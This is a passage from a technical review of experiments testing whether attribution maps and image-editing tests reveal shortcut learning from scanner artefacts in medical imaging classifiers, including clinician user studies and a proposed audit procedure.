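SSIM(a, b) = [(2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐ_b + C₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)],

where μ is the average value in the window, σ² is the variance and σₐ_b is the covariance. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero, and they can cause trouble. Take two unrelated noise patterns with an average of zero, and set C₂ to 0.0009, a common choice for images with values between 0 and 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the index is about 0.0009 / 2.0009, or 0.0004. If the noise has the same pattern but a standard deviation of 0.003, the index is 0.0009 / 0.000918, or 0.98. The patterns have nothing in common in either case.

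Something similar may explain a result that Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) report in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They fed heat maps of random noise into the three measures and got values of 0.965 to 0.996, which would mean that noise finds a known artefact almost perfectly. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023, and they used this to argue that even modest values are meaningful. The two groups probably scaled their images differently. Because an index like this can score noise near 0 or near 1, every new experiment needs a baseline.

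The unknown-artefact measure lacks a more important baseline. Values of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity on the scale Adebayo and colleagues use. Taken literally, this means that the maps of faulty and clean models looked quite different even on films without a tag, which would help an auditor. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag.

They may be right, because networks can produce different maps for reasons unrelated to any fault, as Arun and colleagues found when they trained the same kind of network twice. The 2022 experiment needed a comparison between two clean models that started from different random parameters. If the maps from two clean models also had a similarity of 0.37, the planted tag would have had no measurable effect on the maps for ordinary films. If their similarity were 0.80, the tag would have changed the maps a great deal.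 Adebayo and colleagues trained five models for each condition, so they could have made this comparison, but they don't report one.

The false-alarm finding is more reliable because it comes from comparing clean and faulty models against the same ideal map with the same index. A badly scaled index would affect the scores of both.

### SHAP and Attri-Net on chest X-rays

A year later, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They trained models to recognise an enlarged heart on CheXpert films and planted three artefacts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the X-ray machine can cause, and a slanted dark area covering part of the bottom of the film. They added the artefact to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training films and none of the negative ones, which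 gave them intermediate models as well as extreme ones.

The test films contained the same artefact in the same proportion as the training films, as they would if they came from the same hospital. The AUC therefore rose with contamination, reaching almost 1 at 100%, so anyone choosing a model by AUC would have picked the worst one.

Sun and colleagues used two measures. Confounder sensitivity is the fraction of the artefact's pixels that fall among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution:

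CS = (artefact pixels in the top 10%) / (all artefact pixels).

If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the sensitivity is 0.75. A random map would score about 0.10. The other measure is the normalised cross-correlation between a model's maps of the same film with and without the artefact. A value of 1 means the map hasn't changed. When adding the artefact changes the diagnosis, the map should change too, so a low value is good. This measure doesn't require a clean version of the model, and rescaling a map doesn't affect it, so it is more robust than the comparisons between models in the 2022 study.

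The researchers tested guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs when parts of the image are hidden) and Gifsplanation (which generates altered versions of the image). They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that first produces a map for each disease and then makes its prediction from the map with logistic regression, so the map doesn't have to be reconstructed afterwards.

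SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal of high sensitivity and low correlation. SHAP did extremely well on tags but poorly on the bright lines. It works on regions of the image, and a small tag fits inside one region while a long thin line crosses many. Only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way people could interpret. Guided backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the model had learned the artefact, as in the 2022 study. Sun and colleagues plot each method's scores without listing the values, so it is hard to say how large these differences are.

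They conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour, which implies that a practitioner with an ordinary network should try SHAP first. The experiment supports a narrower claim.

All three artefacts were visible and had a definite location in the film. The study did not test anything like noise, blur or a change of reconstruction kernel. The measures also cover only films on which the artefact reversed the diagnosis, with at most 100 films per test. The artefact's effect is strongest on these films, and an auditor looking at a random sample would also see weaker cases. Some models trained with 100% contamination had no such films, so there is no result for them.

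The same filter makes the false-alarm test harder to interpret. At 0% contamination, Sun and colleagues expect a good method to score 0, because the model never learned the artefact. But the filter keeps only films on which the artefact changed the diagnosis anyway. A dark area over the bottom of the film might hide the edge of the heart, and a faithful map could reasonably highlight that area.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that guided backpropagation can't separate a faulty model from a clean one. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SHAP or Attri-Net with these measures, and Sun and colleagues didn't test blur. Attri-Net can't help a hospital that has bought another model, because it replaces the classifier instead of explaining it.

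### Training a classifier to read the maps

Cardozo and colleagues responded differently to the 2022 paper, suggesting that the maps of faulty models might contain signs of the fault that people can't see. To test this, they replaced the human reader with another neural network.

They used two collections of toy images, dSprites and 3dshapes, which contain simple shapes such as hearts and ovals. They planted a small square in one corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 clean ones. They then computed integrated gradients maps for many images, using a randomly chosen model for each, and trained a classifier to tell from the map alone whether the model was faulty. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each kind, using images it had not seen.

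The idea has a basis in information theory. If half the maps come from faulty models, the best possible classifier has an average loss, in bits, of

loss = 1 − D_JS,

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If faulty and clean models produce maps with the same distribution, D_JS is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If their maps never overlap, D_JS is 1 and the classifier makes no mistakes. Real classifiers fall short of the best possible one, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead, with 50% as the guessing rate. Random heat maps scored 51%, as they should.

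| Planted artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes, no artefact in the image | 3dshapes, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% |

The classifier did better than guessing even for noise, the artefact here most like a scanner effect. It also beat guessing on images that had no artefact and belonged to a class unconnected to it. On 3dshapes it was nearly perfect on those images too, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps that would have revealed the fault to a person. This is strong evidence that maps can contain traces of an unknown shortcut. Accuracy differed greatly between the two collections of very simple images, so these results give little basis for predicting accuracy on radiographs.

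The classifier was trained on maps from 70 models with the same planted square, then tested on a new model. The artefact was therefore unknown only in a limited sense, although the paper's title refers to unknown correlations. The experiment doesn't show whether a classifier trained on squares would detect a stripe.

A hospital with one model of unknown status can't copy this method, because the classifier needs many models whose status is known. To make them, the hospital would need the developer's training images and training procedure, since maps also vary with the type of network. It would also have to decide which artefact to plant, which brings back the problem of the shortcut nobody suspects. At 200 models per artefact, testing for the six suspects listed earlier would mean training 1,200 models.

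A developer is in a better position and might manage a smaller version. The accuracies above are for single maps, so combining maps from many patients could help assess a model more accurately. How much it would help is unclear, because maps from the same model are likely to share errors.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) proposes an automated audit of attribution maps that looks for hidden patterns without training hundreds of models. It is meant for cases such as chest X-rays and brain MRI, where a network can recognise a patient's sex from features that people can't see. The audit looks for correlations between ranked attribution profiles to locate regions where the shortcut may lie. The auditor has to name the attribute, such as sex, but doesn't have to specify where it appears in the image.

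### Forcing a model to use the artefact

A high spurious score proves that adding the tag can change a prediction, but not that the model ignores everything else. On a tagged film of a child before puberty, the tag and the bones both favour one answer, and the model may be using both. A map that highlights both would then be correct, but it would score lower because the ideal map shows only the tag.

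In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) had raised this objection to an earlier experiment with dogs and birds on planted backgrounds. They found that a model trained on those pictures could score well using the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so a correct map would not necessarily highlight only the background.

Their solution is to damage the labels first. Each label keeps its value with probability r and flips otherwise. A model that uses only the original content of the image can then expect an accuracy of at most

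max(r, 1 − r).

With r = 0.5, the labels are random and that limit is 50%. The researchers then add an artefact to every image whose new label is positive. A model that reaches 95% accuracy must be relying almost entirely on the artefact, because nothing else in the image predicts the label.

They also count a map as correct if it highlights a place where an artefact could have been. If a watermark always appears in the top corner of positive images, an empty top corner is a good reason for a negative prediction, so a map should highlight it.

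Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models on pairs of similar-looking bird species with five artefacts: a blurred periphery, a darker centre, a stripe of altered colour, a stripe of noise, and a watermark. About 70% of the models exceeded 95% accuracy. In those models, the share of attribution that falls in the affected region should be close to 1, but no method consistently achieved this. SHAP did best, yet it averaged only 0.69 when the region covered 40% of the image, where a uniform map would score 0.40.

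The presence of a watermark was often easier to detect than its absence, so a map may be especially misleading to a radiologist about why a model called a film normal. SHAP's score for watermarks rose with their size, which is a drawback because auditors most need help with artefacts they can't easily see. None of the methods was reliable for faint artefacts.

The study's practical advice is to do a dry run. Before explaining the real model, the developer trains a few models that have to use a known feature and checks that the planned method highlights it. In radiology, this could mean planting a copy of the suspected side marker on films with randomised labels. If the method misses the marker in these models, a normal-looking map of the real model doesn't show that it ignores the marker. The dry run should also include clean models so that the developer can check for false alarms.

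### Recent tests, from watermarks to real scanners

Several newer methods have been tested this way. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, the researchers used synthetic shapes to compare the method's scores with the measured effect of changing each feature. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* describes a method that totals attribution by type of object. It found planted shortcuts in everyday photographs even when only a small fraction of the images contained them.

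*ICON decomposition* (2026) includes a more demanding test. The researchers trained ten skin-cancer classifiers on data in which the dark circle of a microscope view was tied to the label at levels from 0% to 90%, and measured how much of each model's accuracy came from the circle. ICON gave the circle more importance the more a model relied on it, and gave near-zero importance to concepts the model hadn't learned. Three rival concept-based methods showed only small and inconsistent differences between a clean model and one trained at the 40% level. The field lacks such graded evidence for heat maps of radiographs. But ICON is not a heat-map method, and its user must supply the concepts.

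The most worrying recent evidence on false alarms from heat maps comes from Clark and colleagues' experiment with watermarked pictures of cats and dogs. Besides the networks trained with uneven and even watermarks, they trained networks on pictures with no watermark. They measured the average attribution inside the watermark's area relative to the whole image. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been tied to the class in training explained at most 3%.

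All five methods in that test behaved this way, including integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge filter that uses no model. The watermarks also got much less attribution when the researchers encoded bright areas with low numbers instead of high ones. Some radiology archives store films with inverted colours, so the same marker could look important at one hospital and unimportant at another.

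Some of the highlights may accurately reflect what the network computes. For example, a network trained with watermarks on half of each class might use the watermark's shape to subtract it from the animal underneath. But a highlighted watermark is still a false alarm for an auditor who wants to know whether the network uses it as a shortcut.

These results also cast some doubt on SHAP's successes. Zhou and colleagues used GradientSHAP, and in their image tests the artefact was always tied to the label. Part of the 0.69 could therefore reflect how conspicuous the artefacts were. Sun and colleagues used a version of SHAP that hides whole regions, which Clark and colleagues didn't test, so the good result for tags may still hold.

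Nearly all the artefacts so far are drawn on top of an image. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real change of scanner. It uses breast MRI scans of more than 900 patients at one American hospital, made with magnets of either 1.5 or 3 tesla. The researchers planted the artefact by choosing patients, without altering any pixels. In the field-strength dataset, every training image with a tumour came from one strength of magnet and every one without came from the other.

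Networks trained on these images reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same pattern, but 52% to 55% on randomly chosen test patients. Networks trained on random samples without the pattern scored 77% to 82% on test patients. Won and colleagues repeated the field-strength experiment ten times with different patients and got similar results. Accuracy dropped in the same way on a second dataset, in which images with tumours were upside down relative to those without. Linking the label to ethnicity, menopause or type of surgery reduced test accuracy much less, to around 70% or higher.

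People can't tell the 1.5-tesla images from the 3-tesla ones by eye, so the field-strength dataset is a hard and realistic test for explanations. Won and colleagues didn't try any explanations on it, but in reply to their reviewers they promised to release the trained models with the data, so that other groups could compute explanation maps without training their own models.

Those maps will be tricky to score because field strength affects the whole image, so the artefact's attribution share is always 1 and an ideal map would highlight everything. A useful test would have to measure whether maps from the field-strength models differ from those of the clean models by more than the clean models' maps differ among themselves. One reviewer complained that the dataset's experiments used different numbers of images, which makes them hard to compare. The dataset's perfect link between field strength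 and tumour is also much stronger than anything a hospital is likely to have.

### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly good audit can produce mostly false alarms if few models have the fault. Suppose 20 of every 100 models rely on a certain shortcut, and an audit with attribution maps flags 80% of those models but also 40% of the clean ones. The audit would then flag 16 models that rely on the shortcut and 32 that don't. These rates are invented, since no study has measured them for hospital models.

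| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the shortcut | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clean models | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Of the 48 flagged models, only 16 have the shortcut, so one flag in three is right. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f],

where π is the share of models with the shortcut, s is the share of those that the audit flags, and f is the share of clean models that it flags.

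In this example, a flag raises the chance of a shortcut from 20% to 33%, which justifies a closer look but not rejecting the model. Without a flag, the chance falls to about 8%, or 4 in 52. That is some reassurance, but it depends on the audit flagging 80% of faulty models. For a diffuse artefact, the audit might flag 40% of faulty models and 40% of clean ones. The chance of a shortcut would then be 20% with or without a flag.

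Either of two changes could make two in three flags correct. The first is to cut false alarms from 40% to 10%, which would give 16 correct flags and 8 wrong ones. The second, which doesn't require a better map, is to audit only the models that already look suspicious. If counting scanners against labels picks out a group in which half the models have the shortcut, then among 100 of those models the original audit flags 40 faulty ones and 20 clean ones.

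## Whether people notice the problem from the explanation

In most audits, a person decides whether a map looks suspicious. How often an audit flags faulty and clean models therefore depends on that person as well as on the attribution method.

### Two hundred people rate a dog classifier

Besides measuring the maps, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to judge models that recognise dog breeds, some of which relied on a planted artefact. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave a reason.

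The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one of them about possible artefacts. There were four explanation conditions: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV's concept scores, a ranking of the most influential training images, and a control condition with only the model's predictions. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
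|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only TCAV brought the faulty model's rating below 3, the middle of the scale, and only when people had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods helps people detect an artefact they haven't heard of, and that only TCAV helps them detect one they already know about.

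The results in the table are slightly more favorable to the maps than that. Among people who had no warning, SmoothGrad lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the clean model's at 4. These readers apparently noticed something that made them unsure of the faulty model, but they didn't reject it.

The table is also less favorable to TCAV. With TCAV, the warning lowered participants' rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2, but it lowered their rating of the clean model too, from 4 to 3, so the gap stayed at one point. Participants became stricter, but it isn't clear that they became better at telling the models apart.

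Medians on a five-point scale are crude, though. People who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model one point higher than the clean one, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the artefact made the faulty model's predictions look better. This is a reason not to read too much into any one-point difference in the table.

Thirty participants were machine learning researchers, 21 were practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. None were radiologists. Their task was in one respect easier than an audit in radiology, since anyone can see which part of a picture is the dog. But a radiologist with a patient to treat might look more carefully than a volunteer rating a dog classifier.

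A smaller experiment suggests why people who notice an odd map may still accept the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and maps. With input gradients, a model that relied on the picture's background got a median rating of 2, compared with 4 for a clean model. The medians were the same with SmoothGrad, but with integrated gradients both models got 3.

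For every type of map, most participants said that the faulty model's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some recommended the model anyway. Participants were much firmer in rejecting a model trained on wrong labels, which got median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, and they mostly gave its predictions as the reason. Relying on predictions makes shortcuts hard to find, because a model with a shortcut usually makes good predictions on images from its own hospital.

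### Clinicians and a biased chest X-ray model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether maps protect clinicians from a biased model. In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

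Each clinician first saw two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists three biases, one for each diagnosis. Depending on the clinician's group, the biased model gave a high score for

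- pneumonia to every patient aged 80 or over,
- heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, or
- COPD whenever the researchers had applied a particular processing filter to the X-ray.

The filter is the closest of the three to an acquisition shift. Clinicians saw a Grad-CAM heat map whenever the model's score for a diagnosis was above 50 out of 100.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

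| Predictions | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and the maps made little difference. Jabbour and colleagues found a benefit of 2.3 points from adding maps to the biased predictions, but it was not statistically significant. The maps also came with a gain of 1.5 points for the standard model, so there is little evidence that they helped with bias in particular.

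The confidence interval for the 2.3 points runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the evidence doesn't show that maps are useless here. At the top of that range, maps would recover nearly two-thirds of the lost accuracy. They could also make the loss worse, and a full recovery is very unlikely.

The researchers had tried to make the fault easy to see. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a map from the age-biased model, which the team had trained to predict age and presented to clinicians as a pneumonia model. The map highlights the collarbones, ribs and spine, whose density changes with age, rather than the lungs. The patient had no pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. In an interview published by The Hospitalist, Jabbour said the team had expected participants to notice such maps and disregard the predictions.

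This is over-reliance, or automation bias, in which people follow a computer's advice even when they have reason to doubt it. The drop in accuracy came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. All three biases make that error more likely. A shortcut can also make a model miss a disease, and clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study would have had no warning of that, because low scores came without a map.

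The participants were hospital generalists with a median age of 34, and radiologists might understand the maps better. The study was also a web survey, and clinicians may behave differently on a ward. Each clinician saw only three biased cases, so they had very little evidence from which to work out that a model gives every patient over 80 the same answer.

### Radiologists and highlighted regions

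*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) studied 220 physicians. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, 132 were radiologists and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, with the patient's history and advice from a simulated AI assistant that was about as accurate as an expert. The assistant gave either a local explanation, which pointed to a region of the X-ray, or a global one, which showed similar images from earlier cases.

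The type of explanation affected the physicians' diagnoses and their trust in the assistant, even when they weren't aware of it. Senior author Paul Yi says in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* that both radiologists and other physicians tended to trust the advice more quickly when it came with local explanations, whether or not the advice was right.

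Because the assistant was simulated, the experiment can't show whether real attribution maps are accurate. It does show how people react to a highlighted region, and the reaction is worrying because a map may simply lead radiologists to agree with the assistant faster instead of making them more careful.

The effect probably depends on what the explanation looks like. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations in medical imaging, found that explanations helped people when correct advice came with a correct explanation and incorrect advice with an incorrect one. When wrong advice came with a correct-looking explanation, people were misled into agreeing with it. A model that relies on traces of the hospital in the image could give wrong advice with a correct-looking explanation if some of those traces lie over the lung.

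*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports a related limit from a user study of PET-CT scans, which doctors use to determine how far a cancer has spread. Explanations of individual lesions let readers catch the model's mistakes about those lesions, but not faults in how it combined them into a stage. Readers most trusted a format that followed their own clinical reasoning, although this similarity isn't evidence that the model reasoned the same way.

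Results across medicine are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that measured performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The review also cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice appropriately reduced clinicians' trust.

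In one of the sounder experiments covered by another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% once SmoothGrad maps were added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it could partly reflect practice because the conditions came in sequence.

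Written explanations may do more for accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists made 2,020 assessments with advice from GPT-4, now an old model. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade report on the experiment, says radiologists did best when the advice came with step-by-step reasoning. But radiologists could be more accurate on average and still not notice when a model relies on a shortcut.

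Many studies measure trust instead of accuracy, and trust is even less useful to an auditor. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with more trust in four of seven imaging studies, but more trust is undesirable if the model is faulty.

### One map or hundreds

Readers in these clinical studies use one map to make a decision about a patient, whereas a developer auditing a model can look at hundreds of maps to judge the model itself. Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes (2025), in *Explainable AI in medicine*, note that most explanation tools suit developers better than clinicians, who have little time and need short explanations relevant to the case.

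Suppose a shortcut shows up clearly in the maps of 5% of films. A radiologist who reads 20 films will see one such map on average, and has a 36% chance of seeing none. One map with a bright side marker is easy to dismiss. A developer with 1,000 maps will have about 50 examples, and can check whether they come from the same scanner.

The developer can also check whether clean models' maps highlight the same thing. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, those maps often highlighted the tag too. A radiologist can't make this comparison because they have no clean model.

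Radiologists have other advantages. They know the patient, and may know that the diagnosis is wrong, or that the bright line on the map is a chest drain inserted an hour earlier. A developer without medical training might mistake the drain for anatomy. It would be sensible for radiologists to report odd maps, along with the film and the diagnosis, and for developers to look for patterns in the reports. Hospitals shouldn't rely on radiologists to catch a biased model case by case, because a similar safeguard failed when Jabbour and colleagues tested it with other clinicians.

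### A procedure for reviewing maps

The experiments suggest how a developer could organise a review to give readers a better chance. It takes one suspected artefact at a time.

1. **Name the suspect.** Tell readers what to look for, such as the side marker, because people without a warning didn't reject faulty models. Choose films that contain the artefact, and compute maps for the diagnosis it is associated with.
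2. **Mix in maps from clean models.** Warnings can make people stricter towards every model, as the TCAV ratings suggest. Train several models of the same type on films in which the artefact is unrelated to the diagnosis, and compute their maps for the same films.
3. **Add models with a known fault.** As in Zhou and colleagues' dry run, train a few models that have to use the artefact, and check that readers can pick them out.
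4. **Blind the readers.** Shuffle the maps and hide which model each one came from. Hide the predictions and accuracy figures too, since people tend to judge a model by those. Have at least two readers, one of them a radiologist, rate each map separately from 1 to 5 for reliance on the artefact.
5. **Record the threshold first.** Write down which result will trigger an investigation before anyone sees a map. Otherwise a team may do what many of the 54 quality testers did, and notice that the maps look wrong without acting on it.

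A simple threshold is to investigate if the audited model's average rating is higher than that of every clean model. If the audited model is really no different from K clean ones, the chance that it comes out on top is

1 / (K + 1).

That is a false alarm rate of 20% with four clean models and 5% with 19. The calculation treats each model as one observation, however many maps it produces. It also assumes that the clean models resemble the audited one in everything except the artefact, so they should be trained on the same number of films.

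A test with 20 films, one audited model, 19 clean models and three models with a known fault produces 460 maps, which take each reader about 77 minutes at ten seconds a map. Training the models will often take more resources than the reading. A team that tests six unrelated suspected faults at the 5% level has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm.

Readers should have space to note anything else that looks odd. Their notes can add to the list of suspected problems, but these additions need a separate review with new films, because people who look through 460 maps will probably find something strange in a few of them.

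A hospital that bought its model usually can't train versions of it on clean data. It can still list suspected features in advance, hide the model's predictions from readers and set a threshold beforehand. It can also make a rough comparison with the same model's maps for another diagnosis. In the PadChest X-rays, the scanner's maker was strongly associated with a collapsed lung but hardly with an enlarged heart. If readers find the "R" marker equally prominent in the maps for both diagnoses, the attribution method may just be highlighting the marker's edges.

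When an artefact is diffuse, such as noise or blur, readers will often fail to identify even the models with a known fault. The maps may still contain the information, since Cardozo and colleagues' trained classifier found traces that people couldn't see. If readers miss the known faults, the team should record that the review could not test for the artefact, rather than that the model passed.

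## Confirming a suspicion by changing the image

If a review flags the side marker, readers found it prominent in the model's maps, but the model's score may not depend on it. The team can test whether it does by changing only the marker on the film and running the model again.

Changing the image lets you compare each film with an edited copy of itself, so the patient and the disease stay the same. Comparing films that have the marker with films that don't is a weaker test, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the marker might come from the ward with the sickest patients.

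The basic quantity is the change in the model's log odds,

Δ = ln[p\*/(1 − p\*)] − ln[p/(1 − p)],

where p is the predicted probability of disease for the original image and p\* is the probability for the edited one. Log odds reveal changes that are hard to see in probabilities near 0 or 1. A drop from 99.9% to 99% looks trivial, but the odds have fallen from 999 to 1 to 99 to 1.

### Covering the suspected artefact

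The easiest test is to cover the marker in every film that has one and compute Δ. This is occlusion applied to one chosen place. If the marker was raising the score, Δ will be negative.

The auditor also needs to know how much the score moves when any patch of that size disappears. DeGrave and colleagues used 1,000 random patches for this when they swapped side markers. If m out of K random patches change the score at least as much as covering the marker does, the p-value is

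(m + 1) / (K + 1).

If none of 99 random patches produces as large a fall as covering the marker does, the p-value is 0.01. A consistent fall across many films, larger than nearly all random patches produce, confirms that the model relies on something in the covered area.

The result can depend on what the auditor uses to replace the removed part of the image. In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) examined Sybil, a model that predicts a person's lung cancer risk from one CT scan. They replaced lung nodules (small lumps that may be cancerous) with four simple fills: two kinds of average, the median, and a fixed value for lung tissue. A nodule's measured contribution varied far more between these fills than between five runs of an image generator. The comparison is a little unfair, since different fills will naturally disagree more than repeated runs of one method,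 but it is still a good reason to try more than one fill.

A result of zero isn't conclusive either, because the model may find the same clue elsewhere in the film.

### Covering the disease and keeping the rest

In the reverse test, the auditor covers the part of the image where the disease should be and measures the model's AUC on what remains. A model that relies only on the disease should score about 0.5. The auditor can run this test without suspecting a particular artefact.

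Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Spurious Correlations with Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, proposed this as a routine check. In software engineering, a sanity test is a quick search for obviously false results before slower and more expensive testing. Their example was a model for detecting pancreatic cancer on CT. The 82 normal scans came from a public collection made with Philips and Siemens scanners, and the 82 abnormal scans came from another made with General Electric scanners, so the scanner's manufacturer predicted the label perfectly.

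They trained the same kind of network on four versions of the scans and tested each network on held-out scans of the same version:

| What the images contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| Only the pancreas, with any tumour | 0.82 |
| The whole scan | 0.95 |
| The scan with the pancreas removed | 0.97 |
| Only noise | 0.98 |

The network with no pancreas to look at did better than the one with nothing else.

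The noise images test for a diffuse artefact, which no mask can cover. To make them, the researchers subtracted each slice from its neighbour, which cancels most of the anatomy. They cut the result into patches of 30 × 30 pixels, discarded any patch with visible structure, averaged the rest and enlarged the average to full size. Most of what remains is texture from the scanner and its software. Some information about the patient could survive, because the number of usable patches may depend on body size, and averaging more patches leaves weaker noise.

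These AUCs show that the scans contain a strong clue unrelated to the pancreas, but not that the network trained on whole scans uses it, because the networks that scored 0.97 and 0.98 were trained on altered images. To test the original network, the auditor has to run it on the altered images without retraining it. Mahmood and colleagues also tested each network on the other versions of the images and concluded that their system failed every sanity test.

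The AI performed significantly worse on 116 new patients, with and without cancer, who had all been scanned on the same model of General Electric machine. This is consistent with the AI using the type of scanner as a shortcut. But these scans also began about 40 seconds after the contrast injection, compared with 70 to 85 seconds in the training data, so the timing may explain part of the drop.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, for five findings. They trained networks on whole films, on films without the lungs, and on the lungs alone. They made the last two versions in two ways, by cutting along the outline of the lungs and by cutting a rectangle around them. A hole cut along the outline still shows the lungs' shape and leaves the heart visible between them, while a rectangular hole removes both.

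Networks trained and tested on films with the whole rectangle removed still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every finding, and pneumonia had the lowest. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts probably don't explain the result.

The networks trained on whole films are the better test of what a network relies on. For all five findings, they did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. When the images showed only the lungs, cut along their outline, the networks were near or below chance for pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

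I put more weight on the network's success with the lungs removed than on its failure with only the lungs visible. Two lungs on a black background look like nothing in the training data, which alone could make a network fail but is much less likely to make one succeed. The lungs-only films may also have lost real signs of disease, since an effusion collects outside the lung, and performance recovered as the researchers enlarged the visible area.

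A network can also infer the diagnosis from the mask itself, since even a rectangle's size and position could differ between sick and healthy patients. In a parallel experiment on eye photographs, Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for only one group of patients. After the smallest enlargement, a network that saw only the optic disc, where doctors look for glaucoma, separated the groups perfectly. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Yet these eye models had appeared free of shortcuts in the basic test, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.44 once the disc was removed. That test covers the diagnostic region, so it can't detect a shortcut inside it.

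A radiology resident with five years of experience also read some of the altered X-rays. The resident identified two of 35 findings in films with the lungs masked out, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. The networks were mostly using features that this reader did not recognise as disease.

Sourget and colleagues used SHAP to look for shortcuts. On whole films, the maps highlighted pacemakers when the network predicted an enlarged heart. On films with the lungs masked, they highlighted the edges of the image for no apparent reason. The researchers warn that SHAP explains one image at a time and may miss a shortcut that affects every image, such as the noise of a particular scanner. They also say that masking measures only the risk of shortcut learning. That seems right, because the rest of the film contains real information about the patient, such as age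 and build.

### Pasting the artefact into other images

Pasting a marker onto a film takes more care than covering one, but it can reveal a clue that covering misses. If the film has no other trace of the hospital, the pasted marker is the only clue to where it was taken.

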